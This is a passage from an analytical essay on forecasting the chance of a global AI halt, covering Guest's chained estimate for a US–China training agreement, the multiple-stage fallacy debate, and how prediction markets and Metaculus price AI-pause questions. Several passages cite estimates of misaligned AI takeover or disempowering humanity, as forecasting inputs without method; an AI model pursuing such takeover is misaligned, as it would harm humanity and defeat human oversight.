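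The range is only as reliable as the reference classes behind it, and three classes chosen by the same person may share the same mistake. The great-power figure, in particular, rests on a handful of cases that scholars have no agreed way of counting. Still, using reference classes makes disagreements more specific. Two people who began by arguing over whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons can now argue over whether 3% is too low and whether that class should get 40% or 60% of the weight. In this example, the choice between those weights changes the answer by only two percentage points.

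## Estimates built from a chain of conditional steps

Weighted reference classes give a number for a halt without any account of how the halt would come about. A forecaster can instead write the halt as a sequence of events, estimate the chance of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

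This multiplication rule holds for any events, so mistakes come from the individual estimates, or from a list of events that omits something necessary or includes something unnecessary.

### Guest's chain for a US–China agreement

The most detailed chain of this kind for AI comes from Oliver Guest, who in 2023 studied the prospects for an agreement between the United States and China on AI training. He called it CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). It would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. Regulators would judge the danger by proxies such as the size of the run. Inspectors and monitoring devices on the chips would check compliance, and members would try to keep AI chips out of countries that had not joined.

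CHARTS would allow a run that regulators considered safe, even one that produced the most capable system yet, so it would amount to a global AI halt only if they considered no such run safe. Guest's numbers are therefore on the high side as estimates of a halt by this route.

His headline figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that policy elites and the general public in both countries have had a risk awareness moment. Guest defined the term in Rethink Priorities' *Risk Awareness Moments* as a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A warning shot or a new book could cause one, or opinion might shift gradually.

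He also assumed that advocates would push hard. At least ten people of median seniority would work full-time, mainly on getting the agreement, when the field of AI governance concerned with the long-term future had only about 100 people. They would also accept a loss of credibility like the one some people attribute to "Slaughterbots", a campaign against autonomous weapons that some US officials found sensationalist.

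Guest compared several negotiation formats and thought the most likely to succeed was one in which the United States and some allies informally agree on the terms they want, then negotiate with China as a bloc. Given his two assumptions, he put the chance that the allies agree on terms at 60%. Widespread fear of AI would make agreement more likely, while distrust of China, the burden of inspections and a reluctance to limit their own freedom of action would make it less likely. If the allies did agree, he put the chance of serious negotiations with China at 70%. They would already have overcome many of the obstacles, but the two sides might still fail to agree on adequate verification. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which Guest rounds to 40%.

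Guest calls negotiations "serious" if all parties are so motivated that they would eventually reach an agreement, provided no catastrophe or point of no return came first. His 70% is therefore the probability of something much more demanding than American and Chinese diplomats sitting down to discuss AI training. A reader who thinks such talks would probably start, but would often collapse over inspections, should give a lower number.

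Both percentages come from Guest's own judgement. He looked hard for data on how often states conclude the agreements they propose, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. Kreps's list of arms control proposals might help estimate that rate, but only for proposals that governments had formally made.

### How long the negotiations would take

Guest had much better data on how long negotiations last. He chose five reference classes, gave each a weight, and averaged them.

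| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover a key category of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries under the NPT | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the NPT to the inspection agreement taking effect |
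| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

*Guest's reference classes for the time it takes to reach an agreement.*

The weighted average is 4.5 years. More than 40% of that comes from the inspection agreements, which differ from the rest because a country could join the NPT and then take years to complete the paperwork with inspectors. Dropping them and rescaling the other weights gives 3.3 years. Some treaties also appear in more than one class, and Guest warns that this makes the combined data look less varied than they are.

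He adjusted the 4.5 years to a best guess of four, with a 90% interval of two to eight. He counted those years from the risk awareness moments rather than from the start of formal talks, which would add some months. But his largest adjustment was downward, because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the leaders in his historical cases. He made smaller adjustments because AI agreements are difficult to verify and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. Leaders might also stall deliberately while they learned more about the dangers.

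### Completing the chain

Guest did not estimate the probability of an agreement arriving in time. He left out the chance that the risk awareness moments happen before the point of no return, and how much time would remain between them and that point. He also noted that the negotiations might raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. A forecaster can instead start from an incident by replacing the awareness moments with a warning shot, as Metaculus did in questions for a 2023 workshop, but still has to estimate the time left before the point of no return.

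The following numbers complete the chain purely as an illustration. Suppose the awareness moments have a 50% chance of happening. For the length of the negotiations, Guest pictured a roughly lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. His interval of two to eight years runs from half the median to double it. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. The chance of a signature within t years is then

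Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For three years this is 25%, and for six years it is 83%. The whole chain becomes

- three years left: 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.25 ≈ 5%
- six years left: 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.83 ≈ 17%

The estimate is 1% with two years left and cannot exceed 21% even with unlimited time. Adding three years before the point of no return more than triples the chance of an agreement under the same political assumptions. How much time is left depends mostly on how fast AI improves and what dangerous systems can do, which diplomats are poorly placed to judge. Two people with identical views about Washington and Beijing could therefore give estimates of 5% and 17% because they disagree about how much time is left.

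*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His median date for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028, about two years from now. If that were the point of no return, and everyone relevant had a risk awareness moment tomorrow, the chance of an agreement would be about 2% on Guest's figures.

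Yet Kokotajlo and his colleagues give a 5–20% chance to the agreement they propose in *AI 2040: Plan A*, or something like it. Several things could explain the gap. Kokotajlo's median leaves half of his probability for later dates, and full automation of research might not be the point of no return. Governments that believed they had two years might also negotiate much faster than any in Guest's table. The event is also different, since the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). Development would continue for years under the agreement, with a pause once AI surpassed top human experts in the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, and he discusses why in a Lawfare podcast.

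### When the steps depend on each other

Many chained estimates are wrong because they treat the steps as independent. If one shock makes every step more likely, the product of the steps' separate probabilities will be far too low.

Suppose a halt requires American leaders to become alarmed, the allies to agree on terms and China to join. Suppose also that a major AI disaster has a 30% chance of occurring, and that each step has an 80% chance if it occurs and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step's overall chance is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%, and multiplying three of these gives 3%. The true chance of a halt is 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.1³, or 15%. A forecaster gets the same answer by conditioning each step on the earlier ones. If American leaders are alarmed, a disaster has probably happened, so the chance that the allies agree is 64%, and if they do, the chance that China joins is 78%.

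Guest avoids most of this problem by assuming the awareness moments at the outset. He also thought they would tend to coincide, and was about 70% confident that one among American policy elites would lead to one among their Chinese counterparts within a year. A reader who mistakenly treated awareness moments among elites and publics in the two countries as four independent events, each with a 50% chance, would get a joint probability of 6% instead of the 50% used above.

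Dependence can also make the product too high. Guest points out that the events most likely to alarm people, such as an AI system causing a catastrophe short of extinction, would come when AI was already close to being able to do much worse. Governments may therefore be most likely to become aware of the danger in the futures with the least time left. Suppose that in half of all futures alarming systems appear early, and governments have an 80% chance of becoming aware but only three years left to act. In the other half, progress is gradual, the chance of awareness is 20% and six years remain. The average chance of awareness is 50% and the average chance of finishing in time is 54%. Multiplying the averages for all the steps gives 11%, while calculating the product for each kind of future and then averaging gives 8%.

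### Missing routes and missing obstacles

Multiplying the steps in a chain gives the probability of one route to an outcome, so the result is too low if there are other routes. Guest's 60% and 70% apply only if the allies agree among themselves first. He thought there was a 30% chance that direct talks between Washington and Beijing were the more promising format. If direct talks had a 15% chance of succeeding when the allies-first format failed, the combined probability would rise from 42% to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.15, or 51%. He also left a 10% chance that an agreement would not need an awareness moment among policy elites in either country, and he thought rivalry alone might justify weaker restrictions on training.

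Leaving out obstacles has the opposite effect. The completed chain ends at signature, but a signed agreement does not halt any training until states comply with it. Guest thought there was about a 70% chance that, half a year after signing, states would have brought CHARTS fully into effect or would at least be following most of it informally. Including this step lowers the estimates from 5% and 17% to about 4% and 12%. The poor record of treaties outside trade and finance is a reason to go lower still.

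Verification could be a larger obstacle than Guest allowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that the vast majority of verification methods were not ready and would need years of research and development. For example, a secure processor attached to existing chips to check what they were computing might take up to two years to design and test. If only three years remained, work that started after the awareness moments could use up most of that time.

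Scher and Thiergart also suggest a way around the delay, since physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This makes verification partly a political problem again, because a state has to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable facilities. Guest's small adjustment for verification is reasonable if fear makes leaders willing to do that, but four years looks optimistic if it doesn't.

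### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks people should not use chains like this at all. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he criticises the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from the crowded early campaign to the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%.

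Yudkowsky blames three habits for making these estimates too low. People underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look improbable. Someone who never goes above 80% for a single stage will give at most 33% to an event with five stages and 11% to one with ten.

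The Trump example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Markets were pricing the last two stages at about 80% and 90%. Replacing Silver's 50% figures for those stages with the market's raises his forecast only to 4.5%. Getting to 12% requires raising the middle stages too, for example to 60%, 70% and 80%, on the grounds that each success should have made Silver more confident of the next. Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in 2015 might not have been crazy. He criticizes Silver for not updating the probabilities of later stages on the assumption that Trump had won the earlier ones.

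Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds an example of an unnecessary stage. Silver had listed a convention fight as the sixth stage, but Trump avoided it by winning enough delegates during the fifth.

Yudkowsky's worst example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had ignored other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is fair, because one election and one unresolved dispute about cryonics don't show how chains perform in general.

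A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. With about thirty steps, hardly anyone could properly revise each probability to reflect this.

A more recent dispute concerns a global halt directly. A philosophy blogger writing as Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower humanity, using a chain of five ways the catastrophe might not happen. One was that people would catch dangerous AI systems misbehaving, shut them down and ban them worldwide until researchers had solved alignment. He gave this a 60% chance, assuming that researchers had built such systems and failed to align them.

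Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, objected that this one step contains at least five. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. Harms also thinks governments are more likely to respond to a warning shot by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on state-controlled ones, racing each other for superintelligence.

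The point about racing is serious, because it means alarm may not lead to restraint at all. The arithmetic is less persuasive, because Harms lowers the estimate by splitting one step into five just after accusing the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The five parts are also linked, since people who have noticed a frightening AI are more likely to band together against it. Five parts with a 90% chance each give about the blogger's 60%, while an 80% chance each gives about one in three, and no historical record is good enough to settle which chance is right.

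Chains can also produce large numbers. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a three-step chain to estimate about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He added that even this seemed too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen even if not all three steps held. They still disagreed, but breaking the estimate into steps let them see which claims to argue about.

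Bentham's Bulldog replied that people also make the opposite error and forget to multiply. A 1974 text by Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Farnam Street, supports this. Kahneman wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, because they start from the chance of a single one and adjust too little. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, because Kahneman describes people who judge the whole outcome by intuition, whereas Yudkowsky describes people who multiply but start with estimates for each step that are too low.

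For estimating the probability of a halt, a short chain that accounts for how the steps affect each other is better than a long one. Harms advised the blogger to use only two stages, one for whether people build superintelligence and one for what happens if they do. Guest's two political steps and one deadline come close to that. Yudkowsky would reject even these, but a forecaster who doesn't break the halt into parts can't see that the time left can matter more than the politics.

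### Estimates that depend on what people do

One condition on Guest's 40% is that people work hard for the agreement, so it is not a forecast of what will happen if they don't. It also doesn't measure how much the effort would achieve, because Guest didn't estimate the chance of serious talks without it. If that chance were 36%, a hard push would add six percentage points, and if it were 5%, it would add 37.

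A halt would be a decision, so any forecast of one includes a guess about how hard people will try to bring it about. For this reason, Harms objects to treating the possibility of a ban as a cause for comfort. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligence, partly because governments might ban it. If everyone who read that figure relaxed, fewer people would campaign for a ban, and 10% would become too high. A pessimistic estimate can also make a ban less likely if it persuades campaigners to give up when they could have succeeded.

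Guest argues that advocates could cause a risk awareness moment, or bring one forward, by raising the alarm. But he warns that publicity might speed up AI development or attract reckless developers. In the illustrative chain with three years left, if a campaign raised the chance of awareness from 50% to 55% but shortened the remaining time by six months, the chance of an agreement would fall from 5% to 3%.

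A person deciding what to work on needs to know how much an effort would change the probability, which may have little to do with how high the probability already is. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes a similar distinction between how likely a scenario is and the "leverage" that resources have within it. The completed chain can show how the change varies with the step that an effort improves. The improvements in the table are invented and not equally difficult to achieve.

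| What effort achieves | Gain with three years left | Gain with six years left |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious talks rises from 36% to 42% | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Chance of awareness moments rises from 50% to 55% | 0.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Median negotiation shortens from four years to three | 5.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Point of no return comes one year later | 5.3 points | 1.6 points |

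*Change in the chance of a timely US–China agreement, in percentage points, using the illustrative chain.*

With three years left, saving a year doubles the chance of an agreement, while a campaign that makes awareness somewhat more likely barely changes it. With six years left, the four gains are much closer in size. The best use of effort therefore depends on the deadline, and a halt is much less likely when the deadline is close.

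In 2023, Guest recommended that about eight people a year work on international agreements, mostly by researching strategy, drafting concrete proposals and watching for openings. He was most enthusiastic about developing ways to monitor computing power. He thought that pushing for CHARTS would take 20 to 30 people and should wait unless an exceptional opportunity arose. Scher and Thiergart found that some verification methods need an early start, which supports preparing first. But if the deadline is as close as Kokotajlo's median suggests, there may be no time to prepare before campaigning.

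The value of making an agreement more likely also depends on how much safer the agreement would make the world. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares a future with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work with one in which only a small team inside an AI company tries to reduce the risk. Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% in the cooperative future and 45% in the small-team future. On those numbers, a campaign that shifted five percentage points of probability from the small-team future to the cooperative one would cut the risk of takeover by about two points, even if cooperation remained unlikely.

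## Prediction markets and public forecasting questions

Guest's 60% and 70% are one researcher's judgements, whereas prediction markets and forecasting sites pool the judgements of many people, who revise them as news arrives. Most of their questions about slowing AI concern events short of a global halt, such as a treaty between the United States and China, a pause by one company, or a government order against one model. To use the resulting probabilities in estimating the chance of a halt, a forecaster needs to know how the platform produced them and what would count as a Yes.

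### From a price to a probability

On Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade with real money, a Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If Yes costs 13 cents, someone who puts the chance at 20% would buy it, while someone who puts the chance at 5% would rather buy No, which costs about 87 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Their trades move the price until those who disagree with it have staked as much as they are willing to risk. A price of 13 cents therefore means roughly a 13% chance, with more weight on the opinions of people who bet more.

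Manifold works in a similar way but uses play money, called mana (Ṁ), and traders usually trade against a formula instead of each other. In its basic form, the formula sets the price of Yes at the number of No shares in a pool divided by the total number of shares. A pool with 100 shares of each kind therefore gives 50%. If a trader spends Ṁ50 on Yes, Manifold adds 50 shares of each kind to the pool, then gives the trader Yes shares until the two quantities again multiply to 10,000. This leaves 67 Yes shares and 150 No shares, so the displayed chance rises to 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same Ṁ50 would raise it only to 52%.

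Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site awards them points for accuracy. Its headline figure is a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. The site orders each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 19 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 29 times as much as the oldest. The newest five hold 55% of the weight, so if they agree, their forecast becomes the headline figure regardless of the other fourteen.

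### Where the record is good

The best evidence for prediction markets comes from elections. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, with 964 polls over five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied that polls do at least as well once an analyst corrects them for known biases, so the markets' advantage may be smaller than it looks.

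Interest-rate decisions also suit prediction markets. On 10 October 2026, Kalshi traders gave an 85% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would leave rates unchanged that month. The Fed makes about eight such decisions a year and publishes each one, so traders quickly learn whether they were right and the outcome is not disputed.

Prediction markets are less accurate for more distant events. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices close to the deadline matched observed frequencies reasonably well. For events further off, prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. A global AI halt by 2035 is distant, probably unlikely, hard to define and without precedent, so it is very different from the questions on which markets have earned their reputation for accuracy.

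### Signing a treaty and being party to one

Two sets of Metaculus questions concern a US–China treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires only signatures, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* requires both states to be parties.

| Wording and date of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
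|---|---|---|---|
| "Signed", December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| "Signed", October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| "Party to", October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| "Party to", July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| "Party to", October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

*Metaculus forecasts for a US–China treaty on AI development.*

Some of the gap between the two wordings is reasonable, because a government signs a treaty first and becomes a party only when the treaty binds it. In the United States, that usually takes the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, entered into force ten months after it was signed. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, never entered into force.

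Suppose a treaty is equally likely to be signed in any year, ratification takes one year, and a quarter of signed treaties never take effect. A 35% chance of a signature by 2030 then implies a 29% chance of one early enough to ratify by then, and a 22% chance of a treaty in force. That is close to the 20% on Metaculus, so the difference in wording could account for nearly the whole gap for 2030.

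A one-year delay can't justify the gap for 2040, because it matters much less over fifteen years than over five. The same assumptions turn a 70% chance of a signature into a 51% chance of being party, but the forecast was 37%. At all three dates, the forecast chance of being party was between 52% and 57% of the chance of a signature, although that ratio should have risen as the horizon lengthened. To defend both numbers for 2040, a forecaster would have to believe that nearly half of all signed AI treaties never take effect.

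A simpler explanation is that two small groups gave different answers. Metaculus had only 19 forecasters on the "signed" question in January 2025. By October, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 26 people had answered it, and the figure for 2040 had dropped by about twenty points. If the original 19 did not update their forecasts, the seven newcomers held 60% of the weight and could have caused the drop alone. The "party to" question, with 22 forecasters, moved much less.

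A treaty that stops AI development has to bind both states, so the "party to" forecast gives the tighter upper limit on the chance of a halt by treaty. In October 2025 that limit was 16% by 2030. If one in ten such treaties included a halt, the chance of a halt by treaty would be 1.6%. The limit doesn't cover a halt through parallel national laws without a treaty, and the forecast predates the Trump–Xi summit and the channel for AI incidents.

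Another Metaculus forecast suggests that most of that 16% reflects the chance of mild agreements. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. The subjects differ, but people who doubt that the United States will give up one kind of AI weapon are unlikely to expect it to stop developing more capable AI altogether.

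Only the earliest of these forecasts can be checked so far. Metaculus resolved the "party to" question for 2025 as No, after a forecast of 1%. Eleven people also forecast a 1% chance of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance otherwise. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. The first condition came true, and there was no treaty. A correct 1% forecast with a near deadline is very little evidence about whether the 16% forecast for 2030 is right.

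On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. This suggests that even a disaster might not produce a halt, although whoever resolves the question has a lot of discretion over what counts as "insufficient."

### Pauses by one company

Metaculus and Manifold both hosted a question on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length counted. In late 2024, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* showed 12%, with 57 traders and Ṁ9,225 traded. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) showed 2.5% from 85 forecasters, with the middle half ranging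 from 1% to 5%. The Manifold market copied Metaculus' resolution, so the difference can't come from the criteria, though part of it may come from the months between the two figures. The question resolved No.

The result only slightly favours Metaculus. An observer who thought both figures equally credible beforehand should now be 53% confident in the lower one. Later trading also suggests that 12% was too high. Manifold's price fell to 4%, by which time the amount traded had reached about Ṁ14,000 but the number of traders had risen only from 57 to 59. A few thousand mana from a handful of people closed most of the gap, although part of the fall may reflect the shorter time left. A trader who put the chance at 2.5% in late 2024 could have expected to earn about 11% by buying No and waiting a year or more. Few people seem to have thought this worthwhile, perhaps because mana staked on questions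 that settle within days can grow faster.

Kalshi has a real-money contract that is much easier to satisfy. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Stopping one small experiment for a week could qualify. A trader quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* called the question "weird" because companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns.

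In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) implied a 10% chance of a Yes before 2027, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* implied 13%. Because the terms require so little, those prices probably depended more on whether *The New York Times*, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, would report a pause than on whether one would happen.

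On 10 October 2026, Polymarket posted that there was a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that this was too high to ignore, because traders had real money at risk. Neither the post nor the article gives the amount at risk or the rules for what counts as a pause, so readers can't tell what the traders were predicting. A 40% chance might have been sensible if delaying a single run counted, but it would have been extraordinary if Anthropic had to stop all training within three weeks. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining a month after Polymarket's deadline, but in time for Kalshi's contract, whose terms the delay arguably meets.

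Joint action by several companies is rarer than a pause by one. Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that three or more frontier laboratories would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. About nine months after that deadline, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. This fell short of a commitment but came closer to one than a 10% forecast might suggest.

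Contracts on government action have so far concerned access to particular models. After the US government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, Polymarket listed a contract on whether the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026. In July it traded at 31 cents, with $10,400 in total volume, according to Orrery's *The market moved*. A related contract covered when Anthropic would restore its Claude Fable 5 model to American customers. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), a restoration would count even if it excluded some customers by nationality. Either contract could pay out without any laboratory slowing its research.

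Diplomatic questions also need careful reading. Manifold has one on a joint US–China statement about AI. Near-identical statements from both governments within 24 hours count as a joint statement if cabinet-level officials or their deputies endorse them. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" would not qualify unless Beijing had published a near-identical statement within 24 hours.

### The cost of waiting

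A long deadline can distort a price even if every trader has the same belief. Take a trader who is sure that a halt within four years has a 1% chance, and suppose the platform pays nothing on stakes while money elsewhere earns 4% a year. If the Yes price is q, a No contract costs 1 − q and pays $1 with a probability of 99%. The same money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of 1.04⁴, or 1.17. Buying No is the better choice only if

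0.99 > (1 − q) × 1.17,

which requires q to be above about 15%. At a price of 12%, this trader thinks the contract is overpriced twelvefold and still has no reason to bet against it.

The same reasoning applies to buyers. If money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of G, a trader who believes the chance is p buys Yes only when its price is below p/G, and buys No only when the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − p)/G. The trader does nothing between these two prices.

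| Time to the deadline | Trader who believes 1% stays out between | Trader who believes 10% stays out between |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.0% and 1.3% | 10.0% and 10.3% |
| One year | 1.0% and 4.8% | 9.6% and 13.5% |
| Four years | 0.9% and 15.4% | 8.5% and 23.1% |
| Ten years | 0.7% and 33.1% | 6.8% and 39.2% |

*Prices at which a trader has no reason to bet, if stakes earn nothing and money elsewhere earns 4% a year.*

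A ten-year contract on a halt could therefore trade at 30% even if every trader privately believed 1%. Prices can rise much further above traders' beliefs than they can fall below them, because betting against an unlikely event ties up nearly a dollar to win a few cents. Tying up money for three weeks costs almost nothing, so it can't explain Polymarket's 40%.

Platforms can remove most of this distortion by paying interest. In late 2024 Kalshi began paying about 4% a year on cash and open positions. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a similar reward, but only for selected long-dated contracts. If stakes earn as much as money elsewhere, the price above which a trader who believes the probability is 1% will bet against a four-year contract falls from 15% to 1%. Some distortion may remain, because rates change and traders may compare the platform's rate with the return on shares.

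Even with interest, traders earn very little for correcting the price of a contract that may take decades to resolve. Hugging Face's *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi contracts, includes one that pays if Elon Musk visits Mars before he dies or before August 2099, whichever comes first. In April 2026 buyers of Yes were offering 10 cents and sellers wanted 13. Someone certain that Musk will never go could buy No for 90 cents and collect $1. If that took thirty years, the profit would be about a third of a percent a year on top of any interest. Few people would study the question for that return, so a price of 10 to 13 cents does not show that informed traders put the chance at about one in ten.

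Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters don't bet money. But they also have little reason to think hard about a question that won't earn them points until 2040.

### Long shots and thin trading

Bets on unlikely outcomes are often overpriced, even when the result comes quickly. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) report in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* that bettors on American horse races lose about 61% of what they stake on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer, compared with 5.5% on favourites. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) found the same pattern on Kalshi in *Makers and Takers*, where people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money.

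A reader could roughly correct for this by cutting a 5% price to about 2%. But that correction is based on mostly short-term contracts, and too few contracts on AI halts have settled to check whether it applies to them. Kalshi's terms also set a minimum price step of one cent, so a contract on an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance can't trade at its true value.

Professional traders normally correct errors like these, but they favor markets where more money is traded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports make up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. ClearMarket recorded only $4 of trading in Kalshi's AI pause contract over the 24 hours before its snapshot on 3 June 2026. Kalshi's page showed a total volume of $27,258 in February, while ClearMarket gave about $5,000 in June. The two figures would be consistent if Kalshi counted each contract at its $1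 face value and ClearMarket counted what traders paid, an average of 18 cents. By either figure, trading in the contract is too small to compensate anyone for spending a week studying how laboratories make safety decisions.

The smallest markets reflect very few people's opinions. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* showed 25% in May 2026, based on three traders and Ṁ120. Its criteria also count delays to product releases and cuts in research spending. A newspaper could accurately report that "a prediction market gives a 25% chance of an AI pause by the end of the year", even though the figure comes from three people's views on a much weaker event.

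### People who know, and people who decide

When a few people control an outcome, some of them may be trading on it. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a study of long-shot Polymarket bets (at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less) by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. The group identified 566 suspicious wallets, which had typically placed a lucrative bet from a new account and then disappeared. The 152 that bet on military events won 97.2% of the time on average and made $8 million. If the group chose wallets partly because they had won, the win rate exaggerates how well insiders do, but the record is still hard to explain by luck.

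Insiders can make a price more accurate. The researchers describe a wallet that bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began. Two other people then copied the bet with $200,000 and $100,000. Something similar could happen if an AI company were about to pause. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are already trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. Kalshi bars employees of the four laboratories from its pause contract. A price that jumped to 40% three weeks before a deadline could reflect leaked plans, or rumours of them. This advantage doesn't apply to the question of a halt by 2035, because nobody has inside information about a treaty that no government has yet proposed.

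People who control the outcome can also change it to win a bet. In November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the United States, ordered Kalshi to suspend contracts on what Trump would say. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Is Forced to Halt Bets on What President Trump Might Say*, reports that the regulator is reviewing whether the contracts break a rule against those that are "readily susceptible to manipulation". A contract on whether one company will announce a pause has a similar weakness, since its chief executive can trigger the payout with a short public statement. A contract on a global halt would be far harder to manipulate, because no trader could arrange a treaty between two great powers.

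### Who settles the question

Traders price the chance that a judge will resolve the question as Yes, which can differ a great deal from the chance of the event. Suppose a halt has a 1% chance, and if none occurs, there is a 3% chance that the judge wrongly counts a lesser agreement as one. A contract that pays $1 on Yes is then worth about 4 cents, three-quarters of which comes from the possible mistake. For an event with a 50% chance, the same error rate would add only 1.5 cents.

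Kalshi and Polymarket settle disputes differently. Kalshi's staff decide, and the terms of the pause contract let the company determine payouts if the outcome is unclear. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result, others can dispute it, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on contested cases. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which users challenge results that others regard as settled. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten alleges that a very small number of people hold most of the votes, and that one untrustworthy holder has about a quarter. This is hearsay, but someone would have a motive to buy enough UMA to win a vote if the payout exceeded the price of the tokens.

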